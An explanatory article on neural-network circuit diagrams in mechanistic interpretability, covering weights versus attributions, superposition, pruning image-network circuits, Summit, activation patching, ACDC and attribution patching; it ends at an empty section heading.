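# Circuit diagrams of neural networks: how they are built, how they are read, and how far they can be trusted

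## What does a circuit diagram of a neural network show?

A circuit diagram of a neural network shows part of the arithmetic inside a trained network. Boxes stand for internal components and lines for the connections between them, and a line's thickness or colour usually shows the strength of the connection. Researchers draw these diagrams to explain how a network gets from its input to its output, for instance how an image classifier arrives at the label "dog", or why a language model continues a sentence about Michael Jordan with "basketball". This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what networks do from the computations inside them. Those computations need explaining because, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, people design how a network learns but do not specify what it learns.

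### The parts of a network

The smallest component in most diagrams is a unit, which many papers call a neuron. A unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's output is the unit's activation. Units sit in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change with each input.

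A convolutional network, a design for images, applies each filter, a small set of weights, at every position in the picture, so a filter that detects vertical edges detects them anywhere. Diagrams of these networks usually show one box per filter. The line between two boxes stands for a grid of weights, called the kernel, with one weight for each relative position.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that started this line of work, shows one such grid from the image classifier InceptionV1. The five-by-five grid links an early, crude curve detector to a better one in a later layer. Its positive weights lie along an arc, with small negative or zero weights around them. Positive weights excite the later unit, which means they raise its activation, and negative weights inhibit it. The later unit therefore becomes active when short pieces of curve line up along the arc.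 Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the same unit through negative weights. A person can see from these weights how the network detects a curve.

Language models mostly use another design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer contains attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of ordinary units that works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their output to the stream instead of overwriting it. Apart from a rescaling step, the stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting numbers and everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. This is useful for drawing a diagram because it makes sense to ask how much each part contributed to the sum. At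 the end, the model turns the stream at the last position into logits, one score for each token that could come next, with higher scores for more probable tokens.

### What counts as a circuit

A circuit diagram is a drawing of a circuit, which Olah and colleagues define as a computational subgraph of a neural network. A graph here is a set of boxes with lines between them, and a subgraph keeps some of the boxes and some of the lines. The boxes are features, which are patterns the network represents, such as a curve or a car wheel. A feature may correspond to one unit or to a particular combination of many. The lines are the weights that connect the features in the original network. The circuits Olah and colleagues describe often have fewer than a dozen features.

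Any handful of units and their weights would meet this definition. A circuit is interesting because of the further claim that it produces some behaviour, and later definitions include that claim. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task, and adds that what counts as a circuit in this sense depends on the method used to find it. The boxes have also become more varied. A box in a transformer diagram may be an attention head, a whole MLP or a single feature. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) leaves the choice to the user, within what the architecture allows, so two correct diagrams of the same model may have no box in common.

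A circuit diagram differs from the architecture drawings in textbooks, which show a box for each layer and arrows for the order of computation. An architecture drawing is the same before and after training, so a network that sorts dog breeds and one that spots tumours can share a drawing even though their circuits differ.

A saliency map, by contrast, does depend on what the network has learned, but it marks parts of the input. For an image classifier, software computes how sensitive the output is to each pixel and colours the picture accordingly, which might highlight a dog's snout. The map doesn't show what the network did with the snout. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found one pathway for dog heads that face left and another for heads that face right. The pathways inhibit each other over several layers, and then both feed units that respond to a head facing in either direction. A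 network without these pathways could produce much the same saliency map, but its circuit diagram would look quite different.

### Weights and contributions

Suppose three units, A, B and C, feed one output, which simply adds up what it receives.

| Unit | Activation | Weight to the output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0.4 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Each unit's contribution is its activation times its weight, and the output is 3. If the diagram draws weights, A has the thickest line, C's is nearly as thick, and B's is barely visible. If it draws contributions, B has the thickest line, A's is half as thick, and C has none. Both diagrams are accurate, but the first shows how strongly each unit would affect the output if it were active, while the second shows how much each unit contributed this time.

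Diagrams of weights and diagrams of contributions are easy to confuse, since both show lines of varying thickness between the same boxes. The grid of curve weights in *Zoom In* is a diagram of weights. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, shows contributions. The number on each line is the activation of the source multiplied by a weight. The general term for such a number is attribution.

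### One input or all inputs

On a different input to the same toy network, A has activation 1, B has 0 and C has 0.5, so the contributions are 10, 0 and 4. B contributed the most before and now contributes nothing, although the weights are the same. A diagram of contributions therefore applies to only one input, and is not enough to show what the network does in general.

A diagram of weights holds for every input, but in language models it is hard to read because of what Ameisen and colleagues describe as interference. So many features share the residual stream that nearly all of them have some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together on real text. The weight between such a pair can be large and still never matter, like the 8 on C's line if C were always inactive. When they listed the strongest weights of a feature that promotes the names of games in an 18-layer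 model, many of the connections made no obvious sense. Scaling each weight by how strongly the two features are active together on real text produced a much more sensible list. But it also moved some connections with tiny weights to the top, so the new ranking depended a good deal on the statistics of the text and less on the weights themselves.

Another approach is to narrow the range of inputs. The same team looked only at features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts, all with numbers below 100, and most of the weights between those features could then be clearly interpreted as arithmetic. Other researchers choose a task, collect a set of prompts that involve it, and average the attributions over the set. Barez and colleagues call the result a task-level circuit, to distinguish it from the query-level circuit of a single prompt. Averaging removes the quirks of individual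 prompts, but it can also remove real structure. If a component raises the output by 4 on half the examples and lowers it by 4 on the other half, its average effect is zero, and a diagram of averages would omit it.

Before reading a line in a circuit diagram, it helps to know whether the number on it is a weight or a contribution, and which inputs that number covers.

### Why many diagrams do not draw neurons

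Many units in a neural network detect several unrelated things, so a diagram cannot give every unit a single label. Such units are called polysemantic. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images that an optimiser generates to maximise its activation contain whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny car fronts, which shows that the unit is not responding to some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Polysemantic units are a serious problem for diagrams, because a line between two units with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and the single weight does not separate them.

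The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units, so features have to share units. *Zoom In* describes a case that looks almost deliberate. One layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels, but in the next layer the car feature is spread over several units that mostly detect dogs.

Three features can share two numbers if the numbers may be negative. Suppose feature 1 adds (1, 0) to the pair when present, feature 2 adds (−0.5, 0.87) and feature 3 adds (−0.5, −0.87). These are three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The test for a feature multiplies the pair by that feature's arrow, entry by entry, adds the two products, and treats a negative result as zero. If only feature 1 is present, its own test gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which counts as zero, so the features are not confused.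 If features 1 and 2 are present together, the test for feature 3 still counts as zero, but the tests for features 1 and 2 give only about 0.5 each instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together, as is presumably true of cars and dogs in photographs. The first number is polysemantic because all three features change it.

A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

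Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues stress that polysemantic units do not prove it, citing work in which such units arose even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own.

Since 2024, many diagrams of language models have shown learned features instead of units. To find these features, researchers train a second network, such as a transcoder, to re-express the first network's activity as a sum of many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that these circuits split neatly into a part that depends on the input and a part that does not. The two parts correspond to the activations and weights in the toy network above.

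Researchers still disagree about whether learned features justify the extra work. Ameisen and colleagues found them clearly easier to interpret than raw neurons, as scored by a language model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give a description just as sparse as the features of a sparse autoencoder, a close relative of the transcoder. About a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement, with no second network to train. The two findings are compatible, since a circuit of a hundred neurons is small whether or not each neuron has a single meaning, but they do mean that diagrams of neurons are not necessarily outdated.

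### Removing parts, and two meanings of "faithful"

A contribution is a bookkeeping quantity. To find out what a component does, researchers use ablation, in which they remove the component or replace its activation with another value and see how the output changes. In the first toy example, setting B to zero changes the output from 3 to 1.

The choice of replacement value can change what a component appears to do. Some researchers use zero, others the component's average activation, and others its activation on a different input. Suppose A's average activation is 0.5. Setting A to zero lowers the output from 3 to 2, while setting A to its average raises the output to 7. A appears to raise the output slightly when compared with zero, but its unusually low activation appears to hold the output down when compared with its average. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that the choice can change which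 circuit a method recovers from the same model on the same task.

Ablation can test whether a whole circuit is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. The circuit is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers replace the values of everything outside the circuit. Networks often have several routes to the same answer, so a circuit may be sufficient without being necessary.

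People use "faithful" in more than one sense when they describe a circuit. Barez and colleagues report that it often means both necessary and sufficient. For judging diagrams, a more useful distinction is between output faithfulness and mechanistic faithfulness. Output faithfulness is how closely the circuit, run alone, reproduces the model's output, while mechanistic faithfulness is how far the model uses the steps shown in the diagram.

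If a model works out "Texas" before naming the capital of the state that Dallas is in, a circuit that runs straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" has output faithfulness because it gives the same answer, but lacks mechanistic faithfulness because it skips a step. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same ordered list, so you can't tell from the list which one ran. He worries most about unfamiliar inputs, where two mechanisms that have always agreed may produce different outputs.

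The circuit gets every example of this kind right, so testing it on more of them will not expose the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, but an intervention on the model can. In a similar task, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that encode the step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer. If replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the model changes the answer to "Sacramento", the model was using the state, and the straight line from Dallas to Austin is wrong.

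## How is the diagram of an image network built?

Researchers drew the first circuit diagrams of image networks by hand. For the car detector in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues looked at the units of the previous layer and drew the kernels that connect three of them to the detector. These units respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The kernels show where each part belongs, with the windows above the wheels.

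The previous layer has hundreds of other units, and they have kernels to the car detector too. In discussing their curve detectors, Olah and colleagues acknowledge a "long tail of smaller connections", and say that the ones they drew seem to be the primary story. They may well be right, but a reader can't check this from three kernels. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, ask what justifies the choice of these kernels, and whether the car detector would still respond to the same images if it had only these. They also point out that the diagram goes back only one layer, so it doesn't explain how the network builds the wheel detector.

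### Counting over a class of images

The program Summit chooses the connections automatically. Hohman, Park and colleagues (*SUMMIT*, 2019) ran it on InceptionV1 for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the set of 1.2 million labelled photographs that the network learned from. Each diagram covers one class, such as "tench", a yellow-brown fish.

Summit first finds the filters that respond to the class. For each photograph, it takes each filter's highest activation anywhere in the picture. It converts these peaks into shares of the layer's total and records the filters, strongest first, until their shares add up to 3%. A filter's score for the class is the number of photographs for which Summit recorded it.

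Summit then looks for connections between filters. It measures the influence of an earlier filter on a later one by the highest value in the map that the kernel between them produces. For every filter, it records the five earlier filters with the most influence, and again counts photographs.

This gives a graph with a few thousand filters and a few hundred thousand lines, far too many to draw. Summit chooses among them using personalised PageRank, a variant of the algorithm Google originally used to rank web pages. In PageRank, a page scores highly when high-scoring pages link to it, and the personalised variant also gives some pages a head start. Summit scores filters instead of pages, using the influence counts to set the strength of the links and the activation counts to set the head start. After 100 rounds of scoring, it selects filters in each layer from the highest score down until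 they hold 7.5% of that layer's total score.

In the drawing, each layer is a row, with the layers nearest the output at the top. Each filter is a box containing a feature visualisation, an image optimised to activate that filter as strongly as possible. Boxes are larger for filters that were listed for more photographs, and lines are thicker for connections that were influential in more of them. Hohman and colleagues call the drawing an attribution graph, though the term now usually means a graph of a single prompt in a language model.

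The early layers of the graph for tench have no fish or water features, but they have many detectors for fingers, hands and people. The first fish and scale detectors appear in a middle layer, and they respond only to the body of the fish. Hohman and colleagues looked at the photographs and found that most showed a person holding up a tench. They then checked the lionfish, which has venomous spines and which people don't usually hold, and found no people detectors in its graph.

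That inference is reasonable, but Hohman and colleagues did not test it by switching off the hand detectors to see whether the network would still recognise a tench. Summit's counts can't settle the question because they are computed without the network's score for "tench". A filter can be active in most photographs of a class, and pass its activity on strongly, without making the network any more likely to choose that class. Something similar happened with five filters in early layers, one of which responds to the frame of the image. They looked important in many classes, so Hohman and colleagues excluded them by hand and recomputed all the graphs.

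Summit also misses most inhibition. A kernel with only negative weights produces a map with no positive values, so it will rarely be among a filter's five strongest inputs. A Summit diagram would probably leave out the inhibition between InceptionV1's two dog-head pathways.

### Pruning a network down to one feature

Hamblin and colleagues start from a single feature instead of a class. They remove as much of the network as they can while the feature keeps its activations. Engineers call this pruning, and mostly use it to make networks smaller and faster. Written out, the task is to

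minimise Σᵢ | f(θ; xᵢ) − f(θ′; xᵢ) |

subject to ‖θ′‖₀ ≤ κ, and θ′ⱼ = θⱼ or 0 for every j.

Here f is the activation of the chosen feature and xᵢ is the *i*-th image. The weights of the original network are θ, and those of the pruned network are θ′. The sum measures how far the feature's activations in the pruned network are from the original ones, over all the images. The first condition allows at most κ nonzero weights. The second requires every weight to either keep its trained value or become zero.

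The second condition rules out fine-tuning, which is further training after the cut. Engineers normally fine-tune because they only need the small network to perform well. But during fine-tuning the remaining weights could learn a new way to compute the feature, and the diagram would then show a mechanism that the original network doesn't have.

Hamblin and colleagues remove whole kernels, so in practice κ counts kernels. Each line in the diagram is one kernel, so pruning by kernels keeps the number of lines as small as possible. Engineers usually remove whole filters instead, because that saves more computing time.

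Nobody can try every combination. There are more than 10⁴³ ways to choose 13 kernels out of 12,864, which are the numbers in the example further down. Hamblin and colleagues instead give each kernel a score that estimates how much the feature would change without it, and keep the kernels with the highest scores. Two of the scores they tried are

ActGrad = (1 / HW) Σ | a · ∂f/∂a |

SNIP = (1 / K) Σ | w · ∂f/∂w |

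In ActGrad, *a* is one value in the map that the kernel produces, before the filter adds up the maps from all its kernels. H and W are the height and width of the map. In SNIP, *w* is one of the K weights in the kernel. The gradient ∂f/∂a measures how fast the feature's activation changes when *a* changes slightly. Removing the kernel sets *a* to zero, so *a* times the gradient estimates the effect of removing it. When the feature is a filter, whose output is a map, f is the sum of the absolute values in that map.

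Hamblin and colleagues score a kernel over many images by adding up its scores on each one. Because the scores are absolute values, opposite effects on different images don't cancel, as they can in an average of signed scores.

The estimate can be far off when the network contains ReLUs. Suppose two kernels each pass 3 to a unit that subtracts 5 from the sum and applies a ReLU, so the output is 1. The gradient is 1 for both kernels, so both get a score of 3. But removing one kernel lowers the output only from 1 to 0, and removing the other as well changes nothing. A third score, FORCE, is meant to reduce such errors by pruning in ten rounds and recomputing the SNIP scores each time. In the example, the second kernel's score would drop to zero once the first was removed.

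### How small the circuits get

Hamblin and colleagues tested these scores on AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18, four standard networks trained on ImageNet. They also tested a second AlexNet, which they had trained further with a penalty that pushes kernels towards zero. In each network they picked 60 random filters from the third convolutional layer onwards. They computed the scores from 2,000 ImageNet images, two per class, and cut each filter's circuit to 13 sizes, from 99% of the kernels that can affect the filter down to 0.1%. For each size, they measured the correlation between the filter's activations in the circuit and in the full network.

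The three gradient-based scores did about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead in places. All three beat a simpler score, the average size of a kernel's weights, even in the second AlexNet, where the penalty had already shrunk many of the kernels that the network didn't need. The gradient takes account of the whole path from a kernel to the chosen feature, which the size of the weights leaves out. A kernel may have large weights because it matters to some other feature, yet hardly affect the chosen one because its only path there runs through a weak connection.

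Filters differ widely in how far they can be pruned. Hamblin and colleagues pruned circuits for all 896 filters in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet. In the version trained with the penalty, the correlation stayed above 0.99 for every filter when half of its kernels were kept. Differences between filters appeared at around 20% of kernels and grew as the circuits shrank. Some filters still behaved almost as before with 0.1% of their kernels.

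In the AlexNet trained with the penalty, 81% of the circuits cut to 0.1% had no unbroken path left from the image to the feature, and Hamblin and colleagues counted their correlation as zero. Of the circuits cut to 1%, 6% had no such path.

### A filter drawn with 13 kernels

When a circuit is small enough, a diagram can show all of it, back to the pixels. Hamblin and colleagues give the example of conv3:56, filter 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer. In the full network, 12,864 kernels lead up to this filter, and the diagram shows 13 of them, about one in a thousand. A small scatter plot beside the diagram shows that the filter's activations on the 2,000 images still correlate closely with its original activations.

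The width of a line represents the kernel's ActGrad score, an attribution added up over 2,000 images. Its colour depends only on the kernel's weights and shows whether they are positive or negative on average. This is a crude summary, since the curve kernel in *Zoom In* would get a single colour and the reader would not see its arc.

The boxes contain feature visualisations, as in Summit, but the optimiser generates them with the pruned circuit instead of the full network. This makes a difference for conv3:56. The thickest lines in the diagram suggest that this filter mostly detects a magenta dot right of centre in the patch of image it covers, although its ordinary feature visualisation looks much more complicated.

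Both pictures may be accurate. The optimiser can use all 12,864 kernels to raise the activation, including those that make little difference on real photographs. The pruned circuit contains only kernels that mattered on the 2,000 photographs, so it is probably the better guide to what the filter does with ordinary images.

When they draw a circuit, Hamblin and colleagues also delete any filter that has lost all its kernels, even though it still adds a constant, its bias, to the layers after it. They found that this affected the correlation only in circuits that kept less than 10% of their kernels, and the effect was usually small.

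### Separate circuits inside one filter

The scores depend on the images, so the same method can be used to look for the part of a circuit that handles one kind of image. Hamblin and colleagues used this to study polysemantic filters, which respond to things that seem unrelated. Two such things may share a subtle property that people overlook, in which case a single computation handles both and pruning can't separate them. If the network computes the two responses separately, pruning should be able to keep one and remove the other.

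They tried this on conv5:9, a filter in the AlexNet trained with the penalty, which responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They pruned one subcircuit using only the terrier images and another using only the cylinder images, at 70 sizes from 50% of the kernels down to 0.5%. As the terrier subcircuit shrank, its response to cylinders broke down well before its response to terriers. In the cylinder subcircuit, the response to terriers broke down first. The two subcircuits had mostly the same kernels in the first layer, which detects simple features like edges, but differed in later layers.

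Hamblin and colleagues also tested whether any two sets of images would give two different subcircuits. They mixed the terriers and cylinders, split them at random into two halves, and pruned a subcircuit for each half. This time each subcircuit also preserved the response to the other half, and the two shared most of their kernels. A second filter, which responds to monkey faces and written text, also split into two subcircuits. This is good evidence that neither filter is responding to a hidden property shared by its two groups of images. However, both filters came from a search for filters whose top images fall into distinct groups, so they don't show how often polysemantic filters can be separated.

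The method can also split a filter that seems to detect only one thing. Filter conv4:53 in AlexNet responds to concentric circles. Hamblin and colleagues tested it on quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and rotations, then pruned a subcircuit for one arc that strongly activated the filter. The subcircuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same rotation, but no longer to arcs at other rotations. A subcircuit for a second rotation behaved the same way. Of all the kernels in the two subcircuits combined, fewer than 10% were in both. The circle detector therefore seems to consist of largely separate arc detectors, one for each range of angles.

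They also tested right-angled corners, which lowered the filter's activation at every size and rotation. Subcircuits for two different corners again overlapped by less than 0.1. So the filter rejects squares as well as detecting circles, but a feature visualisation that maximises its activation would not reveal that it rejects squares.

### What the correlation leaves open

The main test of the pruned circuits has a weakness because it uses correlation, which ignores scale. Suppose a filter's activations on four images are 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the circuit gives 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The correlation is 1, although the circuit's values are only a tenth as large. A circuit that gave 6, 4, 2 and 0 would also score 1, since Hamblin and colleagues ignore the sign of the correlation. The formula they aimed to minimise would penalise both circuits heavily.

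They argue that one can easily recover the original activations from those of the circuit. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to learn which images a filter responds to. But the next layer of AlexNet uses the circuit's activations as they are, and a tenth of the usual signal may not be enough to activate anything there. For the terrier and cylinder subcircuits, Hamblin and colleagues measured the difference in activation directly, so those results don't have this problem.

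They also measured the correlation on the same 2,000 images they had used to choose the kernels. A test on more images gives some reassurance. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) mainly study how to tamper with a network so that its circuit diagrams change while its behaviour stays nearly the same. Before any tampering, they pruned AlexNet with SNIP scores and measured the correlation on a large part of ImageNet's training set. Circuits with 60% of the kernels preserved the filters' behaviour well.

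A diagram with 60% of the kernels is too large to read. Nanfack and colleagues drew only the four top filters in each layer, so their diagram has the same problem as the hand-drawn car detector, in that it shows much less than the circuit they measured. The problem is worse for filters in later layers, because more kernels lead up to them. The five convolutional layers of the usual AlexNet have 64, 192, 384, 256 and 256 filters, so about 185,000 kernels lead up to a filter in the last one. Even 0.1% of them would be 185 lines, and most circuits cut to that size no longer reproduce the filter's responses. Filters like conv3:56, whose whole circuit a person can draw and read, are probably a small minority, and they are in the earlier layers.

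### Newer diagrams of image networks

More recent methods deal with size by drawing several small circuits instead of one big one. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (ICCV 2025), Kwon, Lee and Choi start from a single image and look for units whose response to it is in the top 1% of their activations across all images. From each of these units they work forward, layer by layer, towards the output. A photograph of a scoreboard gave 17 circuits in ResNet50, including one for the sky behind it, one for flags and one for a clock.

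Kwon and colleagues include a connection in a circuit only if it passes two tests. First, they set the earlier unit to zero and measure how far the later unit's activation falls. This is an actual ablation, whereas Hamblin and colleagues use a gradient. Second, they list the images that activate each of the two units most strongly and require the lists to overlap more than average. They draw the circuits as Sankey diagrams, in which the width of each band shows the strength of the connection. Each box contains four cropped photographs that strongly activate the unit, instead of a generated image.

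The second test makes the circuits easier to read, but it also favours connections that look sensible. A curve detector may be essential to a dog-head detector, but the test would tend to drop that connection if the photographs that activate them most have nothing in common. The first test drops inhibitory connections, because Kwon and colleagues count a rise in the later unit's activation as zero. In a study with 33 people, more than 90% found the connections appropriate. This is encouraging, but the method had already filtered out many connections that people would have found odd.

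The ablation results are more informative. Across 100 photographs, silencing the units in the circuits lowered ResNet50's average logit from 17.2 to 6.4. Silencing the same number of random units lowered it only to 15.7, and silencing the same number from outside the circuits lowered it only to 16.1. The circuits are therefore necessary for much of the output. Kwon and colleagues also conclude that the circuits are faithful, meaning they can do the task independently, but the researchers never ran the circuits alone. They acknowledge that some strong connections remain hard to interpret and that one concept may be spread over several circuits.

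Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, run their circuits without help from the rest of the network. They work with vision transformers, where the boxes in the diagram are attention heads and MLPs. They pair each photograph with a copy in which software has replaced the object with plausible background. They then replace the value each connection carries with its value from the altered photograph, one connection at a time. If the score for the class barely falls, they leave that connection out. In ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections recognised their own class almost perfectly. This test is easier than it sounds because every photograph shows the class in question, so a circuit that always answered "zebra" would pass the test for zebras.

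A second experiment provides stronger evidence. Adding a misleading word to a picture can make the image model CLIP mistake an object for something else. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits that carry the word's effect and suppressed the word's signal in them. When the lettering was large, this reduced the attack's success rate from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%.

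Żukowska and colleagues describe earlier vision circuits, including those of Hamblin and colleagues, as collections of units without the connections between them. That seems unfair to Hamblin and colleagues, whose method prunes kernels, which are connections. The older diagrams are also easier to illustrate, because a filter is easier to show than an attention head. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) points out that heads, like neurons, are often polysemantic. It instead uses replacement models, in which more interpretable features replace the original neurons, an approach first developed for language models.

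## How are the parts of a language model selected by removing connections?

Researchers prune language models much as Żukowska and colleagues pruned vision transformers, by swapping in values from an altered input and checking whether the output changes. They alter text by changing a few words. In most of the resulting diagrams, the boxes are attention heads and whole MLPs.

### Swapping a single activation

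This kind of swap is called activation patching. One of the most studied examples comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. They measured its performance by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

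The altered prompt has the same wording but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so nothing in the sentence points to one answer. To patch a head, researchers save its output on the Ruth prompt, then run the model on the Mary prompt, replacing the head's output with the saved one and letting the later layers compute as usual. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 1.5, the head's information about the names contributed 2. If the difference stays the same, the head may still contribute information about grammar, which the swap leaves intact because both prompts have the same grammar.

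A plain swap doesn't show whether a head affects the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore used path patching, in which the swapped value reaches only one chosen target. They first found the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those, and so on back towards the input.

An attention head chooses which positions to read from by comparing lists of numbers. It computes one list, the query, at the current position and another, the key, at each position it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention that position gets. The head also computes a third list, the value, at each of those positions, and adds the values together, weighted by each position's share.

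In GPT-2 small, some heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before. Other heads move this information to the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of a final group, the Name Mover Heads, so that they attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues fed name tokens through these heads. The input name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

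The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. One group, the Negative Name Mover Heads, lowers the logit of the correct name, perhaps because a hedged prediction incurs a smaller loss when it is wrong. When Wang and colleagues set all heads outside the circuit to their average output on the three-name sentences, the logit difference was still 87% of its normal size. However, they left every MLP in place, and the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. The diagram covers only the attention heads, so it shows little about what the MLPs add.

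The circuit did suggest a way to make the model fail. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. With "Mary had a good day" inserted before the last sentence, the model gave the wrong name the higher logit 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting another "John" instead did not increase errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

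### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a great many patching experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote an algorithm, ACDC, that runs them in a fixed order:

1. A researcher chooses a task, a set of prompts with altered versions, a measure of how much the output has changed, and a threshold τ.
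2. The researcher writes the model as a graph, typically with a node for each head and MLP. Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, there is an edge from every component to every later one that reads the stream.
3. Starting at the output, ACDC takes one incoming edge and replaces the value it carries with the value from the altered prompt. Only the receiving node gets the new value. If the output changes by less than τ, ACDC deletes the edge for good. Otherwise it keeps the edge.
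4. After testing all the edges into a node, ACDC moves to an earlier node and repeats this until it reaches the input.

The usual measure of change is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. ACDC compares the pruned graph with the full model at every step. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.10. ACDC removes an edge if deleting it raises the divergence to 0.12, an increase of 0.02, but keeps the next edge if deleting it would raise the divergence to 0.20, an increase of 0.08. The threshold limits the increase from each deletion but not the total, so a hundred deletions that each add 0.02 would raise the divergence by 2.

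On prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. This mostly shows that ACDC added nothing spurious. On the indirect-object task, it missed the Negative Name Movers, heads that work against the right answer, when the measure was the logit difference. This is unsurprising, since removing those heads makes the logit difference larger. With KL divergence, ACDC recovered them only at very small thresholds. Conmy and colleagues report that the results depend heavily on the settings, and in one case on the order in which ACDC tested the edges.

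The other problem is the amount of compute needed, because every edge requires its own run of the model. This is manageable for GPT-2 small when the nodes are heads and MLPs, but infeasible for single neurons in larger models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

### The gradient shortcut

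Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every swap without carrying any of them out. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, give each edge from a sender *u* to a receiver *v* a score, which one can write as

score(u → v) = (x′ᵤ − xᵤ) · ∂m/∂xᵥ

Here xᵤ is the sender's output on the ordinary prompt, and x′ᵤ is its output on the altered prompt. The metric m could be the logit difference, for example. The term ∂m/∂xᵥ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the receiver's input, computed on the ordinary prompt. If the sender's output is a single number that goes from 2 to 0.5, and the gradient is 0.8, the estimated effect is −1.5 × 0.8 = −1.2. For lists of numbers, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The ActGrad score that Hamblin and colleagues used for image networks applies the same idea,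 with zero as the replacement value.

Scoring all the edges for a pair of prompts takes only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients. Syed and colleagues average the absolute scores over many pairs and keep the edges with the highest averages. On two of three tasks, the resulting circuits matched those people had drawn by hand better than ACDC's circuits did.

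The estimates were not very accurate. On a task about completing Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. A method can rank edges usefully without measuring them well, and the hand-drawn circuits are also an imperfect standard, so I would not give much weight to a narrow win over ACDC. Syed and colleagues recommend using the gradient to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

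The gradient is most misleading where the model's response is flat. When only one key varies, its share of attention follows an S-shaped curve, the logistic function of how well the key matches the query. If the match is 8 on the ordinary prompt and −2 on the altered one, the share of attention drops from 0.9997 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the curve is almost level at 8, with a slope of about 0.0003, so the gradient gives an estimated change of −10 × 0.0003, or −0.003. Kramár and colleagues found many such errors among queries and keys in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model. They fixed most of them by computing the new attention shares exactly and using the gradient only for the computation that follows.

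They also found that the scores can miss a head whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, if a head raises the metric by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, its true effect is 0.1, but overestimating the indirect part by a ninth makes its score zero. To address this, they recompute the scores with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time, so that the two parts no longer always cancel.

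A more general remedy, called integrated gradients, is to average the gradient over several points between the altered and ordinary values, instead of taking it only at the ordinary one. In the attention example, the average slope between −2 and 8 is 0.088, and −10 × 0.088 gives the right answer. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) recommend this version as the default among the thirteen selection methods in their software.

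### When two causes hide each other

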